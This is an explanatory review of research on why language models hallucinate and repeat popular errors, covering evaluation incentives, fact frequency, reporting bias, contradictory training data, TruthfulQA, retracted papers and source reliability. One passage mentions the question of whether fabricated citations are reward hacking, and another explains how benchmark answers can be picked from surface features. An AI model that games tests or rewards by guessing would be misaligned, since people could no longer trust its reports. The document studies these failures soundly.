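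In their *Nature* follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini by answering almost everything, although it is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

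The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for errors in the question. If a test deducts t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and an answer with a 75 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer each question twice and abstain if they judged their answers inconsistent. When the questions mentioned no penalty for errors, this precaution lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71 to 61 per cent. But its score with a point deducted per error rose from 0.43 to 0.52, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected a useful precaution. When the questions stated the one-point penalty, the precaution raised the score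 from 0.46 to 0.55. Stating the penalty did not eliminate overconfidence, however. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and no precaution, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalize caution, but weaker evidence that they caused the guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the fair criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, without separating them empirically.

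Abstaining can reduce errors, but it also withholds correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a simulated model that is well calibrated and wrong 25 per cent of the time. Reducing its error rate to 5 per cent requires withholding 52 per cent of its correct answers. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because a calibrated model may be about equally confident in its right and wrong answers. In the extreme case, a model that is 75 per cent confident in everything, and right 75 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold.

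Current models show that developers can train a model to abstain often when it does not know the answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that deducts points for wrong answers, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4 per cent. This means that, of the questions it did not get right, it answered 4 per cent wrongly and either declined to answer the rest or got them partly right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent.

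### How often a fact has to appear

The theorem about facts that appear once doesn't explain why models invent references to scientific papers. Kalai and Vempala note that even an uncited paper tends to appear on its author's website, in a curriculum vitae and in several indexes. The corpus contains the title more than once, but the network fails to learn it or to produce it when asked.

Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Accuracy rose strongly with that count, and they found the relationship was causal. They estimated that the models of the time would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with little support in the corpus. *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of the small open model nanochat, still found accuracy more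 than twice as high for answers that were frequent in the training data as for rare ones.

Larger models partly compensate for the rarity of a fact. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, checked more than 8,900 of the results against bibliographic databases, and scored each reference from 0 to 1. In three of four model families, a tenfold increase in parameters added between 0.22 and 0.24 to the average score, while a tenfold increase in the amount of scholarly work on the topic added about 0.08. Model size and the amount of work on the topic together explained 60 per cent of the variation across 16 models. Smith and colleagues suggest that networks store more facts than they have dimensions, so the facts overlap and interfere. Repetition would then strengthen the signal of a fact, and extra parameters would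 reduce the interference. Their results fit this explanation but do not rule out others, and the number of papers on a topic is only a rough guide to how often a particular reference appears in training data.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

A wrong answer doesn't show that the network failed to store the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the preceding passage, and as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when they answered without writing out intermediate reasoning. Obscure facts were almost as likely to be encoded as popular ones but much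 less likely to be recalled.

These definitions widen the gap, since encoding requires success on at least one of two tasks, while knowledge requires success on all four questions. Developers are also especially likely to include Wikipedia in a training corpus, so the result provides little evidence about facts from a single obituary. Still, the finding means that some of what looked like missing knowledge in the earlier work on frequency was a failure of retrieval.

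The direction of a question matters because the loss measures only how well the model predicts each word from the words before it. Training on "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" raises the probability of "the Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but the loss on that sentence has no term for the probability of "Oasis" after "the Boardwalk". A model may therefore be able to say where Oasis first played but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. They asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents, such as Tom Cruise and his mother. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

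Newer models still show the reversal curse, but in a milder form. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they picked it from a list. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, and it helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions.

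Allen-Zhu and Li showed in 2023 that, depending on how the corpus is worded, a model can store a fact but be unable to use it to answer questions. They trained models on biographies of invented people, taught them to answer questions about half of those people, and then asked about the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce it word for word but answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly. When each person had several biographies, which gave the same facts in different wording and sentence order, the models answered more than nine in ten correctly. Repeating the facts in varied forms taught the models to associate them with the person's name instead of with the exact words that came before. A fact that appears only once is therefore harder to learn in a usable form, both because it is rare and because it has only one wording.

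### Facts that are too obvious to write

People also leave out what their readers already know. Gordon and Van Durme described this reporting bias in 2013. The phrase "people murder" appears more often in text than "people breathe", so a learner that treated word frequencies as event frequencies would conclude that people murder more often than they breathe. "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" because writers tend to mention a colour when it is unusual.

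More text of the same kind will not correct such frequencies, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong proportion more precise. In 2021 Paik and colleagues found that the colours text-only models assigned to objects matched the skewed frequencies in text more closely than they matched people's judgements. Models also trained on images did better. In principle, text alone might be enough for a model that has learned when writers tend to mention colour, or that relies on a children's book that describes bananas as yellow.

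The best recent evidence on whether scale removes reporting bias comes from image captions. People are more likely to caption a photo "at the game today!" than to say that 37 people are standing behind a field. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated that only 0.1 per cent of the two billion captions in LAION usefully described where objects were relative to one another. Negation was equally rare, since people rarely mention what a photo doesn't show.

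Kamath and colleagues then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions. The versions differed in model size and amount of training data. Increasing scale did not improve performance on spatial relations or on telling "before" from "after", and it improved performance on negation very little. Counting improved with scale, but far too slowly to reach human performance at any practical size. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help.

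Asking people for the missing information worked much better. When paid participants captioned 100 photographs under standard instructions, 2 captions contained a negation and 2 described events in time. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers were 52 and 44. Training an existing model further on data with many more examples of counting raised its counting score from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7 per cent.

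The study's title overstates what these experiments show. Several commercial models from 2024 scored above 90 per cent on spatial relations, and OpenAI's o1 scored 97 per cent on questions about time, but only 65 per cent on negation. Nobody outside the companies knows what data those models were trained on, so they may have succeeded through scale, better captions or both. The OpenCLIP results do show that adding more captions with the same omissions is a poor substitute for using captions that include the missing information.

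### Removing a subject from the corpus

Researchers can also create a gap on purpose and see whether the rest of the corpus fills it. For their 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did poorly on tests of the removed material, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models remained largely ignorant of the material even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

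Deleting whole documents also removes harmless text, so Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a hazardous subject. Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to other abilities. It was also more effective on larger models. For the largest, they estimated that reaching a given level of performance on medical text would take 7,000 times as much computing power with the filter as without it.

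In both experiments, text on neighbouring subjects did not make up for the text that was removed. This was to be expected for arbitrary details, such as the name of a drug or the result of a particular measurement, which no one can work out by reasoning. But the removed text also contained general principles that a capable reader might derive from chemistry or the rest of biology. These models were small and had little ability to reason at length, so their failure is weak evidence of how much of a deleted science a much stronger model could reconstruct.

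## Errors that scatter and errors that writers share

On many other questions, a corpus contains many contradictory answers. Some writers claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and others deny it. An ideal predictor would reproduce this split, adjusted for context. But real networks have limited capacity and may learn some answers more easily than others. If the true answers follow a rule and the false ones don't, a network might come to favour the true answers, even without labels showing which are true.

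Research on mislabelled data gives this hope some support. Rolnick and colleagues found in 2017 that networks could learn the correct pattern even when random labels greatly outnumbered correct ones. This may be largely because the correct label was still more common than any single wrong one. If 30 per cent of the labels are correct and the other 70 per cent are spread evenly over twenty wrong ones, each wrong label has a frequency of only 3.5 per cent. A network that copies these frequencies and outputs its most probable answer will be right every time, without any preference for the truth. An experiment on whether networks favour the truth has to rule out this explanation.

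### Training on both answers

In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. The study first appeared in March 2026, and Krestnikov withdrew several of the original claims in the latest revision.

In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus the errors are scattered, meaning that a random slip spoils one step of each wrong solution, so the answer to this problem might come out as 2x + 11. In another version the errors are shared, meaning that all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type follow one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here.

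The usual test measures how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. When errors are scattered, a score of 50 per cent doesn't mean that the model is indifferent to the truth. Suppose that half the solutions in the corpus are correct and the rest are divided equally among five different errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.1. The correct answer has the higher probability in every comparison, so the model scores 100 per cent just by copying the frequencies.

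Krestnikov therefore lists every false answer that the error generator can produce for a problem and calculates

share = p(correct) / [p(correct) + Σ p(false)],

where the sum covers the whole list. A model that copies the frequencies now scores 50 per cent, however many wrong answers there are.

With scattered errors, the correct answer's share was 59.0 per cent in a model with 86 million parameters. The same model scored 87.4 per cent on the pairwise test, which overstates the preference about fourfold. A second corpus, with one solution per problem and half of the solutions wrong, gave almost the same share, 59.4 per cent. Training therefore favoured correct answers modestly beyond their frequency.

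With a single false rule, the advantage disappeared, because nothing in the training distinguished the rules of algebra from a consistent mistake about them. The correct answer's share was between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent in the main corpus, depending on the size of the model, and between 49.3 and 49.9 per cent in the second. These figures are for problems whose correct and false solutions have the same length, because a model tends to favour shorter text.

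In practice, an assistant gives one answer instead of a distribution, so scattered errors do less harm than the share suggests. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out their most probable solutions, those trained with scattered errors solved 52.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 35.5 per cent for those trained with a shared false rule. This may be partly because scattered errors divide probability among many wrong answers, so the correct answer is more often the most probable one.

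### When the corpus is mostly wrong

Krestnikov also made the errors more common, with four scattered errors for every correct solution. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct answer a 20 per cent share. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36 per cent, or 31 per cent on problems with solutions of equal length. The remaining 64 per cent was divided among about eight false answers per problem, so the correct answer could still easily have the largest share.

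A small majority is enough for a model to favour a shared error. When the false rule supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, a model with 3.5 million parameters ranked the false answer above the correct one in 72 per cent of cases. At 80 per cent, it did so in 90 per cent of cases. Comparing the two answers is a fair test here because each problem has only one false answer. The results for scattered and shared errors come from models of different sizes, but they agree with the theory for sources whose errors are independent and sources that copy the same almanac.

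### When the model can predict the error

Krestnikov first explained the results by compression. A network can store the correct rules compactly but has to memorise scattered errors one by one. A single false rule, however, is as compact as the true one. If compression fully explained the results, the preference for truth should grow as the false system becomes more complicated.

Later experiments point to predictability instead. The wrong answers to multiplication problems were now the correct product plus an offset, and the method of choosing the offset differed between corpora. Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems.

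| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5 to 56.8 |
| By one false rule | 49.3 to 50.7 |
| From the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.1 to 44.7 |
| From the last digits of two or three numbers | 47.6 to 49.2 |
| From the sum of all the numbers | 53.2 to 56.1 |

The models never learned the rule that used the sum of all the numbers, so they treated its errors like random ones. A rule behind the errors mattered only if the model could use it to predict which wrong answer would appear. When one digit was enough to predict the error, the correct answer's share fell below half.

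These models still favoured the correct answer over the particular false answer that the corpus used. Of the probability shared by those two answers, the correct one held between 64 and 72 per cent. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had roughly 43 per cent of the total probability, the false answer chosen by the rule had 23 per cent, and other false answers shared the remaining third. The model had only partly learned which error to expect. Its predictions of the products may also have been less certain, which would lower the correct answer's share without any preference for falsehood. Krestnikov saved only ratios of probabilities and deleted the models, so could not separate these explanations.

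Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system. In the first version, the pairwise score rose from 47 to 88 per cent as the number of false rules went from one to ten, but the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 48 to 39 per cent. The added rules split the probability of false answers among more competitors, so the correct answer won more pairwise comparisons despite its smaller share. Compression remains a possible interpretation, but the experiments don't measure it.

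Two other claims were also dropped. Krestnikov had reported that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance, but this happened because the false solutions were slightly shorter. He had also claimed in the first version that the preference for truth appears at every model size, which it does not. In the main corpus, the share with scattered errors was 19 per cent at 3.5 million parameters and 44 per cent at 26 million. These figures are low because small models are bad at algebra, not because they prefer errors. In a related test, a model of the smallest size put about a third of its probability on false answers even though its corpus contained no false rule.

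One experiment does not fit the contrast between scattered and shared errors. With a single false rule that was constructed differently, the correct answer got 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters, not far below the 59.0 per cent it got with scattered errors, and it got more in smaller models. Krestnikov doesn't know which property of the rule made the difference. So a consistent false rule can do as well as the truth in training, but it doesn't always.

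Other text that conflicts with a shared error might also expose it. When Krestnikov added verification steps to problems with a shared false rule, the smallest model's pairwise score rose from 47 to 71 per cent. This rise would be expected if inconsistency exposes false rules, but Krestnikov did not measure the correct answer's share in this experiment, and the pairwise score has proved unreliable elsewhere.

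The largest of these models is much smaller than commercial ones, and Krestnikov trained it only twice per condition, with less than half a pass through the data each time. Almost all the evidence comes from formal mathematics. When Krestnikov consistently replaced one name with another in Wikipedia paragraphs, models again showed no preference for the true version. Krestnikov could not properly test scattered replacements, because even the simplest paragraphs had about 2,800 possible false names for a single gap, and their combined probability far exceeded that of the true one. The experiments are good evidence that next-token prediction has no general tendency to reject a consistent falsehood, but they can't show how often this matters in a corpus where most subjects are connected to many others.

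### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of shared errors in real text, has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception or superstition. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues were looking for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that have a high probability in the training text. A model that gives such an answer is doing well at its training task.

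TruthfulQA includes many questions chosen for their difficulty. The researchers drafted questions, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they added 380 more of the same kind without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" passed.

The best model was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. When the answer also had to be informative, the model scored 21 per cent and the person 87 per cent.

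Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 per cent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. For the question of what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was only that you smash a mirror, while the largest model's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

As the mirror example suggests, small models sometimes avoided falsehoods by saying nothing useful. This can't fully explain why larger models were less truthful, because they also did worse when they only had to assign probabilities to answers that Lin and colleagues had written. The selection of questions that GPT-3 got wrong can't fully explain it either, since GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend and had no part in the selection. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did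 better. These results support the view that a better model of human text can give less truthful answers when many of the writers share a misconception.

That trend has since ended. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which the benchmark's creators published in January 2025, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, was probably close to human performance on a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. Even models without post-training seemed to improve with scale, although the creators had not rigorously tested how well such models write their own answers.

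Post-training accounts for a substantial part of the improvement. Models that had only been pretrained scored well below chat models that performed equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The comparison used different models from different developers, so it doesn't measure the exact size of the effect. It suggests that pretraining often teaches a model both the misconception and the correction, and that post-training makes the model more likely to report the correction.

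Small models also do far better after such training than the models of 2021 did. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports scores of 61.1 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 76.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the models write their own answers and another model judges them. Asking a model to reason before answering added 12 percentage points on a sample of 200 questions. Reasoning supplies no new documents, so the model could correct at least some of the remaining errors using what it had already learned.

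High scores on TruthfulQA are hard to interpret, however. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6 per cent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. One weakness was that several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could eliminate them together. The version with two answer options was meant to fix this.

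It did so only in part. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) measured six superficial features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negations. A simple classifier that used only these features picked out correct answers 68.9 per cent of the time. The number of negations was the most useful feature, which makes sense because the test is about misconceptions, and the right answer is often that something doesn't happen. The paper also cites an experiment in which a small language model, trained to choose between the answers without seeing the question, was right 83 per cent of the time. Some of that accuracy may reflect real knowledge, since an answer such as "you will develop arthritis" is often recognisably false even without the question.

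The benchmark is also public, so its questions and answers may be in the training corpora of later models. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that this has happened. A low score still shows that a model repeats popular errors, but a high score could mean that it has learned to reject them, that it recognises the style of a correct answer, or that it was trained on the test.

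The remaining errors are hard to detect from inside the model. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) tested an observer that reads a network's activations to catch mistakes in its predictions. On confidently wrong answers to TruthfulQA, the observer scored 0.499 for one model and 0.568 for another, where guessing would score 0.5. A model gives a guess at a stranger's birthday a low probability, which can serve as a warning, but it gives a popular misconception a high probability because it is correctly predicting what people write. Other probes may do better, but a detector of failed predictions is a poor way to find errors that the corpus supports.

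### Retracted findings

Most misconceptions in TruthfulQA have well-known corrections, but in science the correction can be much less visible than the error. A paper may gather citations, press coverage and blog posts for years before the journal retracts it. The retraction may be a short notice on the journal's website, and all the earlier text stays in the corpus.

In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess 217 papers, 30 times each, that had been retracted or had attracted serious concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of them gave the paper a high score.

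The models may have had information about the retractions but left it out because the prompts didn't ask for it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked directly. He gave three openly available models, without internet access, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had received wide public attention. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS classified 82 per cent of the papers as not retracted, Google's Gemma 3 84 per cent, and DeepSeek R1 88 per cent.

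The models had learned something about which papers were retracted, since they identified between 12 and 18 per cent of the retracted papers but wrongly called only about 0.1 per cent of valid papers retracted. Some of the misses may have been failures of retrieval. The models often replied that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, as if the question were about the supplied text. When they recognised a retraction, they usually gave the wrong reason.

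Asking several models would not have helped much. All three wrongly cleared the same 125 papers, when about 98 would be expected if their errors were independent. All three also recognised the same 14 retractions, when independence would predict 0.5. Thelwall suggests that their training data overlapped. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, as it is between writers who copied the same almanac.

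A web search can retrieve the retraction notice, but current evidence doesn't show that assistants reliably use it. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* reports a test of nine free tools on 15 retracted papers. The best, ChatGPT 5, handled eight correctly, and three tools marketed for scientific work never produced a fully correct set of answers.

A model that doesn't know the literature can also look careful on tests of this kind. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked 93 questions about retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT based its answer on a retracted paper in 74 cases, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper each question was about. DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers because it did not find them.

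Journals retract papers for plagiarism and unreliable data as well as for mistaken conclusions, so a retracted finding may still be true. These studies show that models miss important information about a source's reliability, which is a weaker result than showing that they believe falsehoods.

### Outdated medical advice

Medical knowledge offers a different test, because an answer can be reasonable when written and wrong a few years later. The Cochrane Collaboration publishes reviews of the evidence for medical treatments and updates many of them. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found 512 questions on which the reviews' conclusion had changed. In 2011, for example, a review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, the evidence suggested a possible small benefit.

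Eight models had to say whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. They gave the outdated answer to between 32 and 41 per cent of the questions. A model that chose among the three answers at random would do so a third of the time, so these rates are not strong evidence that the models had learned old advice. Comparing their scores against old and new conclusions does not make this much clearer. Six models matched the old conclusions better and two, Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2, matched the new ones better, mostly by small margins.

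Vladika and colleagues have better evidence from a larger set of 16,501 questions. Five models did worse, on average, on reviews published after 2016 than on reviews from any earlier year. The models' training data ended in 2023 or later, so most of these reviews could have been included. In OLMo 2's public training corpus, the titles of older reviews appeared more often than those of newer ones. Older findings have had more time to spread through other people's writing.

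Models recall frequent facts better than rare ones, so they may repeat old advice because it appears more often in their training data. Vladika and colleagues could not test this explanation directly because they did not change the frequencies and retrain a model.

In this case, the corpus usually contains the information needed to correct the error. The later review has a date and often an explanation of what changed. A model that tracks dates could represent both what doctors concluded in 2011 and what they concluded in 2019. But someone who asks for medical advice rarely specifies a year, and the most common answer in the corpus may be an old one.

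### Repetition and majorities

An old claim repeated in a hundred articles may rest on a single study. A hundred independent studies would be much better evidence, but a model that responds to frequency may treat the two cases alike. Researchers have tested this mainly by putting contradictory text in the prompt, where they can control what the model receives.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting details about fictional people, buildings and events, so that nothing in the training data could show which were correct. The models tended to choose the version from the more credible source, a preference they must have learned. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the choice, even though the repetition added no new evidence.

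Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent while keeping at least 72.5 per cent of the original preferences between sources. Developers can therefore weaken a model's tendency to count copies as evidence. The experiment does not show how strongly repetition affects pretraining, where a model learns gradually from many documents instead of comparing two claims side by side.

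Models' answers also seldom mention that sources disagree. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models given contradictory documents overwhelmingly presented a single answer. Several tended to give the version in the language of the question. A user can't tell from one confident answer whether it reflects better evidence, more copies or a match with the language of the question.

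### Measuring truth separately from consensus

On most questions, the consensus is correct, so a model that follows it and a model that tracks the truth give the same answers. They also agree when errors are scattered across many different answers, because the correct answer is then still the most common one, even if most documents are wrong. Only a question on which many writers make the same error can distinguish the two models. To use such a question, a researcher must know the correct answer from something other than a count of documents, and preferably also how often each answer occurs in the corpus.

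| Test | What settles the correct answer | Are the frequencies in the training text known? |
|---|---|---|
| Krestnikov | A computer algebra program | Yes, exactly |
| Lin and colleagues | Reliable published sources, such as Wikipedia pages | No |
| Thelwall | The journal's retraction | No |
| Vladika and colleagues | The latest Cochrane review | Partly, for one model |

The frequencies matter because a correct answer alone is weak evidence that a model resists the consensus. If 80 per cent of the relevant documents now correct a misconception, a model can score well by following the majority. TruthfulQA's questions concern common misconceptions, but the people who hold a misconception don't necessarily write most of the text about it. For example, most articles about whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis may have been written to correct that belief.

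Krestnikov's corpora avoid this difficulty but are less realistic. Their false rules lack authors, dates and rival explanations, all of which might help a model distinguish a good minority argument from a popular error. None of these studies trained a model on realistic text in which a minority had better evidence than the majority.

Outside mathematics, the tests also take their correct answers from experts. TruthfulQA measures whether a model's answers match expert consensus rather than popular belief, and the Cochrane questions measure whether they match recent expert consensus rather than older consensus. Both are useful to measure, since experts are usually more reliable. But if the experts share an error, the test will mark a model that repeats it as correct and one that has worked out the right answer as wrong.

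## How a model learns which sources to believe

The false rules in Krestnikov's corpora had no authors, so a predictor could distinguish good solutions from bad ones only by their answers. Real text contains many hints about who is writing. A web page that has just called the moon landing a hoax is more likely than an encyclopaedia to add that the Earth is flat, and a predictor that learns this connection will have a lower loss on the second claim. Next-token prediction therefore rewards tracking how truthful the current text seems, even if the corpus doesn't label any sentence as true.

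### A hidden bit for truthfulness

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reduces this idea to a model simple enough to solve by hand. Each passage contains two statements, such as that the capital of France is Paris and that Churchill was British. With probability ρ, an imaginary author makes both statements true. Otherwise the author picks each answer at random from a list of A possibilities. Which of the two happens is a hidden bit, because it affects the whole passage but never appears in it. The predictor reads the first statement and the subject of the second, and must then predict the second answer.

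Take ρ = 0.5 and A = 10. A predictor that knows the right answers but ignores the hidden bit gives the right second answer a probability of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/A = 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55,

since a random answer is right one time in ten. Each of the nine wrong answers gets 0.05.

Now suppose that the predictor takes the first statement into account, and that it is true. A truthful passage always begins with a true statement, while a random one does so a tenth of the time. By Bayes' rule,

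P(truthful | first statement true) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91.

The probability of the right second answer rises to 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.1, or about 0.92. If the first statement is false, the passage must be random, and the probability falls to 0.1.

Using the first statement in this way cuts the average loss on the second answer from 1.68 to 1.29. A predictor given the result of the coin toss would do slightly better, at 1.15. As the list of possible answers grows, the benefit of knowing that result approaches −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ). This peaks at 0.69 when ρ = 0.5 and falls to 0.06 when 99 per cent of passages are truthful. A predictor therefore gains less from learning to tell true passages from false ones when the corpus is mostly accurate.

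The errors in this model are scattered. For every subject, the right answer makes up 55 per cent of the text and each wrong answer only 5 per cent. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that "truth" in their model means the answer that is frequent in the training data.

### How a small network finds the bit

To test whether training would produce this strategy, Ravfogel and colleagues built a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network used in most language models. In its simplest form, the network retrieves the stored answer when it reads a subject, then subtracts the answer it reads in the text. The two answers largely cancel if they match but both remain if they differ, so the activation vector has a larger magnitude after a false statement than after a true one.

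The network then rescales the vector to a standard length, a step called layer normalisation. Rescaling a short vector enlarges everything left in it, including the stored answer to the next question, so the network becomes more confident in what it has memorised after a true statement and less confident after a false one. After the rescaling, a flat boundary separates the activations for true and false passages, so moving in one direction corresponds to going from false to true. Researchers call this a linear truth direction and have tried to read it with probes in much larger models.

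Learning happened in two phases. With 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, the network memorised the right answers within 1,000 batches. At that point it predicted the right second answer with near certainty even when the first statement was false. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million passages, and at about the same time the network's confidence began to fall after false statements. This order makes sense because the network must store the right answer before it can compare a false one with it. Making the corpus more truthful delayed the second phase. It still occurred at ρ = 0.999, but not in networks fully trained without any false passages.

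Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences about people and places went through the same two phases, but the researchers had paired the sentences so that each pair was either both true or both false. The experiment shows that networks use such a pattern when it exists, but not how strong the pattern is in natural text.

Ravfogel and colleagues examined 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1 per cent of the events were labelled false, and two false events occurred in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems that false claims cluster together, because labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place therefore counts as a false event, and the clustering may show only that some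 articles are about things that didn't happen.

The results from Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model, are more convincing. It gave the right answer to a question about somebody's language about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95 per cent accuracy in the model's middle and later layers. Shifting the activations along the truth direction generally made the right answer more probable, even after false sentences. The direction therefore affects what the model predicts, although a large model may compute it quite differently from the one-layer network.

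### Truthful personas

Besides a passage's earlier claims, its vocabulary, tone and the name of the publication may also be clues to its reliability. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that truthful writers have enough in common for a network to group them together, and called such a group a persona. A model that has learned a truthful persona from writing on many subjects could apply it to a subject on which it has read only a few of those writers.

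They first tested this on Alpaca, a small assistant, using TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. A probe that read the activations after the question, before Alpaca began to answer, predicted better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Then they trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 74 per cent of the new answers truthful, up from 39 per cent. Human judges found a smaller rise, from 32 to 58 per cent. Training on false answers made the new answers less truthful, and training on ordinary trivia did not help.

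Alpaca can't have learned the test answers from the training answers, so the training must have changed something more general. This may have been a persona or a habit of denying things, since the right answer to a question about a misconception is often "no". On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31 per cent. So there is good evidence that the effect of training on falsehoods carries over to other questions, but little evidence that the effect of training on truths carries over beyond TruthfulQA.

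The second test used an invented arithmetic in which every operator has two meanings. One operator might mean addition to truthful writers and subtraction to untruthful ones, so applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 or 1. When some writers were truthful about all the operators and others about none, a network could predict how a new writer would use an operator that writer had never used. When each writer was truthful about a different set of operators, the network's predictions became erratic, and it predicted that even the most truthful new writer would be wrong about the unfamiliar operator.

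Probes also showed that the network computed both the truthful and the untruthful answer before choosing between them. If large models do the same, post-training may only need to change which answer a model selects. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this is one reason a little training can make a model much more truthful.

### Learning from a track record

In these experiments the network uses a source's reliability to predict text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked whether reliability also affects how much a network learns from new text. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training documents stated who an alias referred to, and others answered questions about it, for example by saying that xyz was a queen.

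Every statement about an alias began with one of two random strings of letters, which served as source names. Statements from the first source always agreed with the questions and answers, and statements from the second never did. In the next stage of training, both sources introduced new aliases, and the model received no questions about them. Later questions about the new people showed that the model had learned more from the source whose earlier statements had agreed with the answers.

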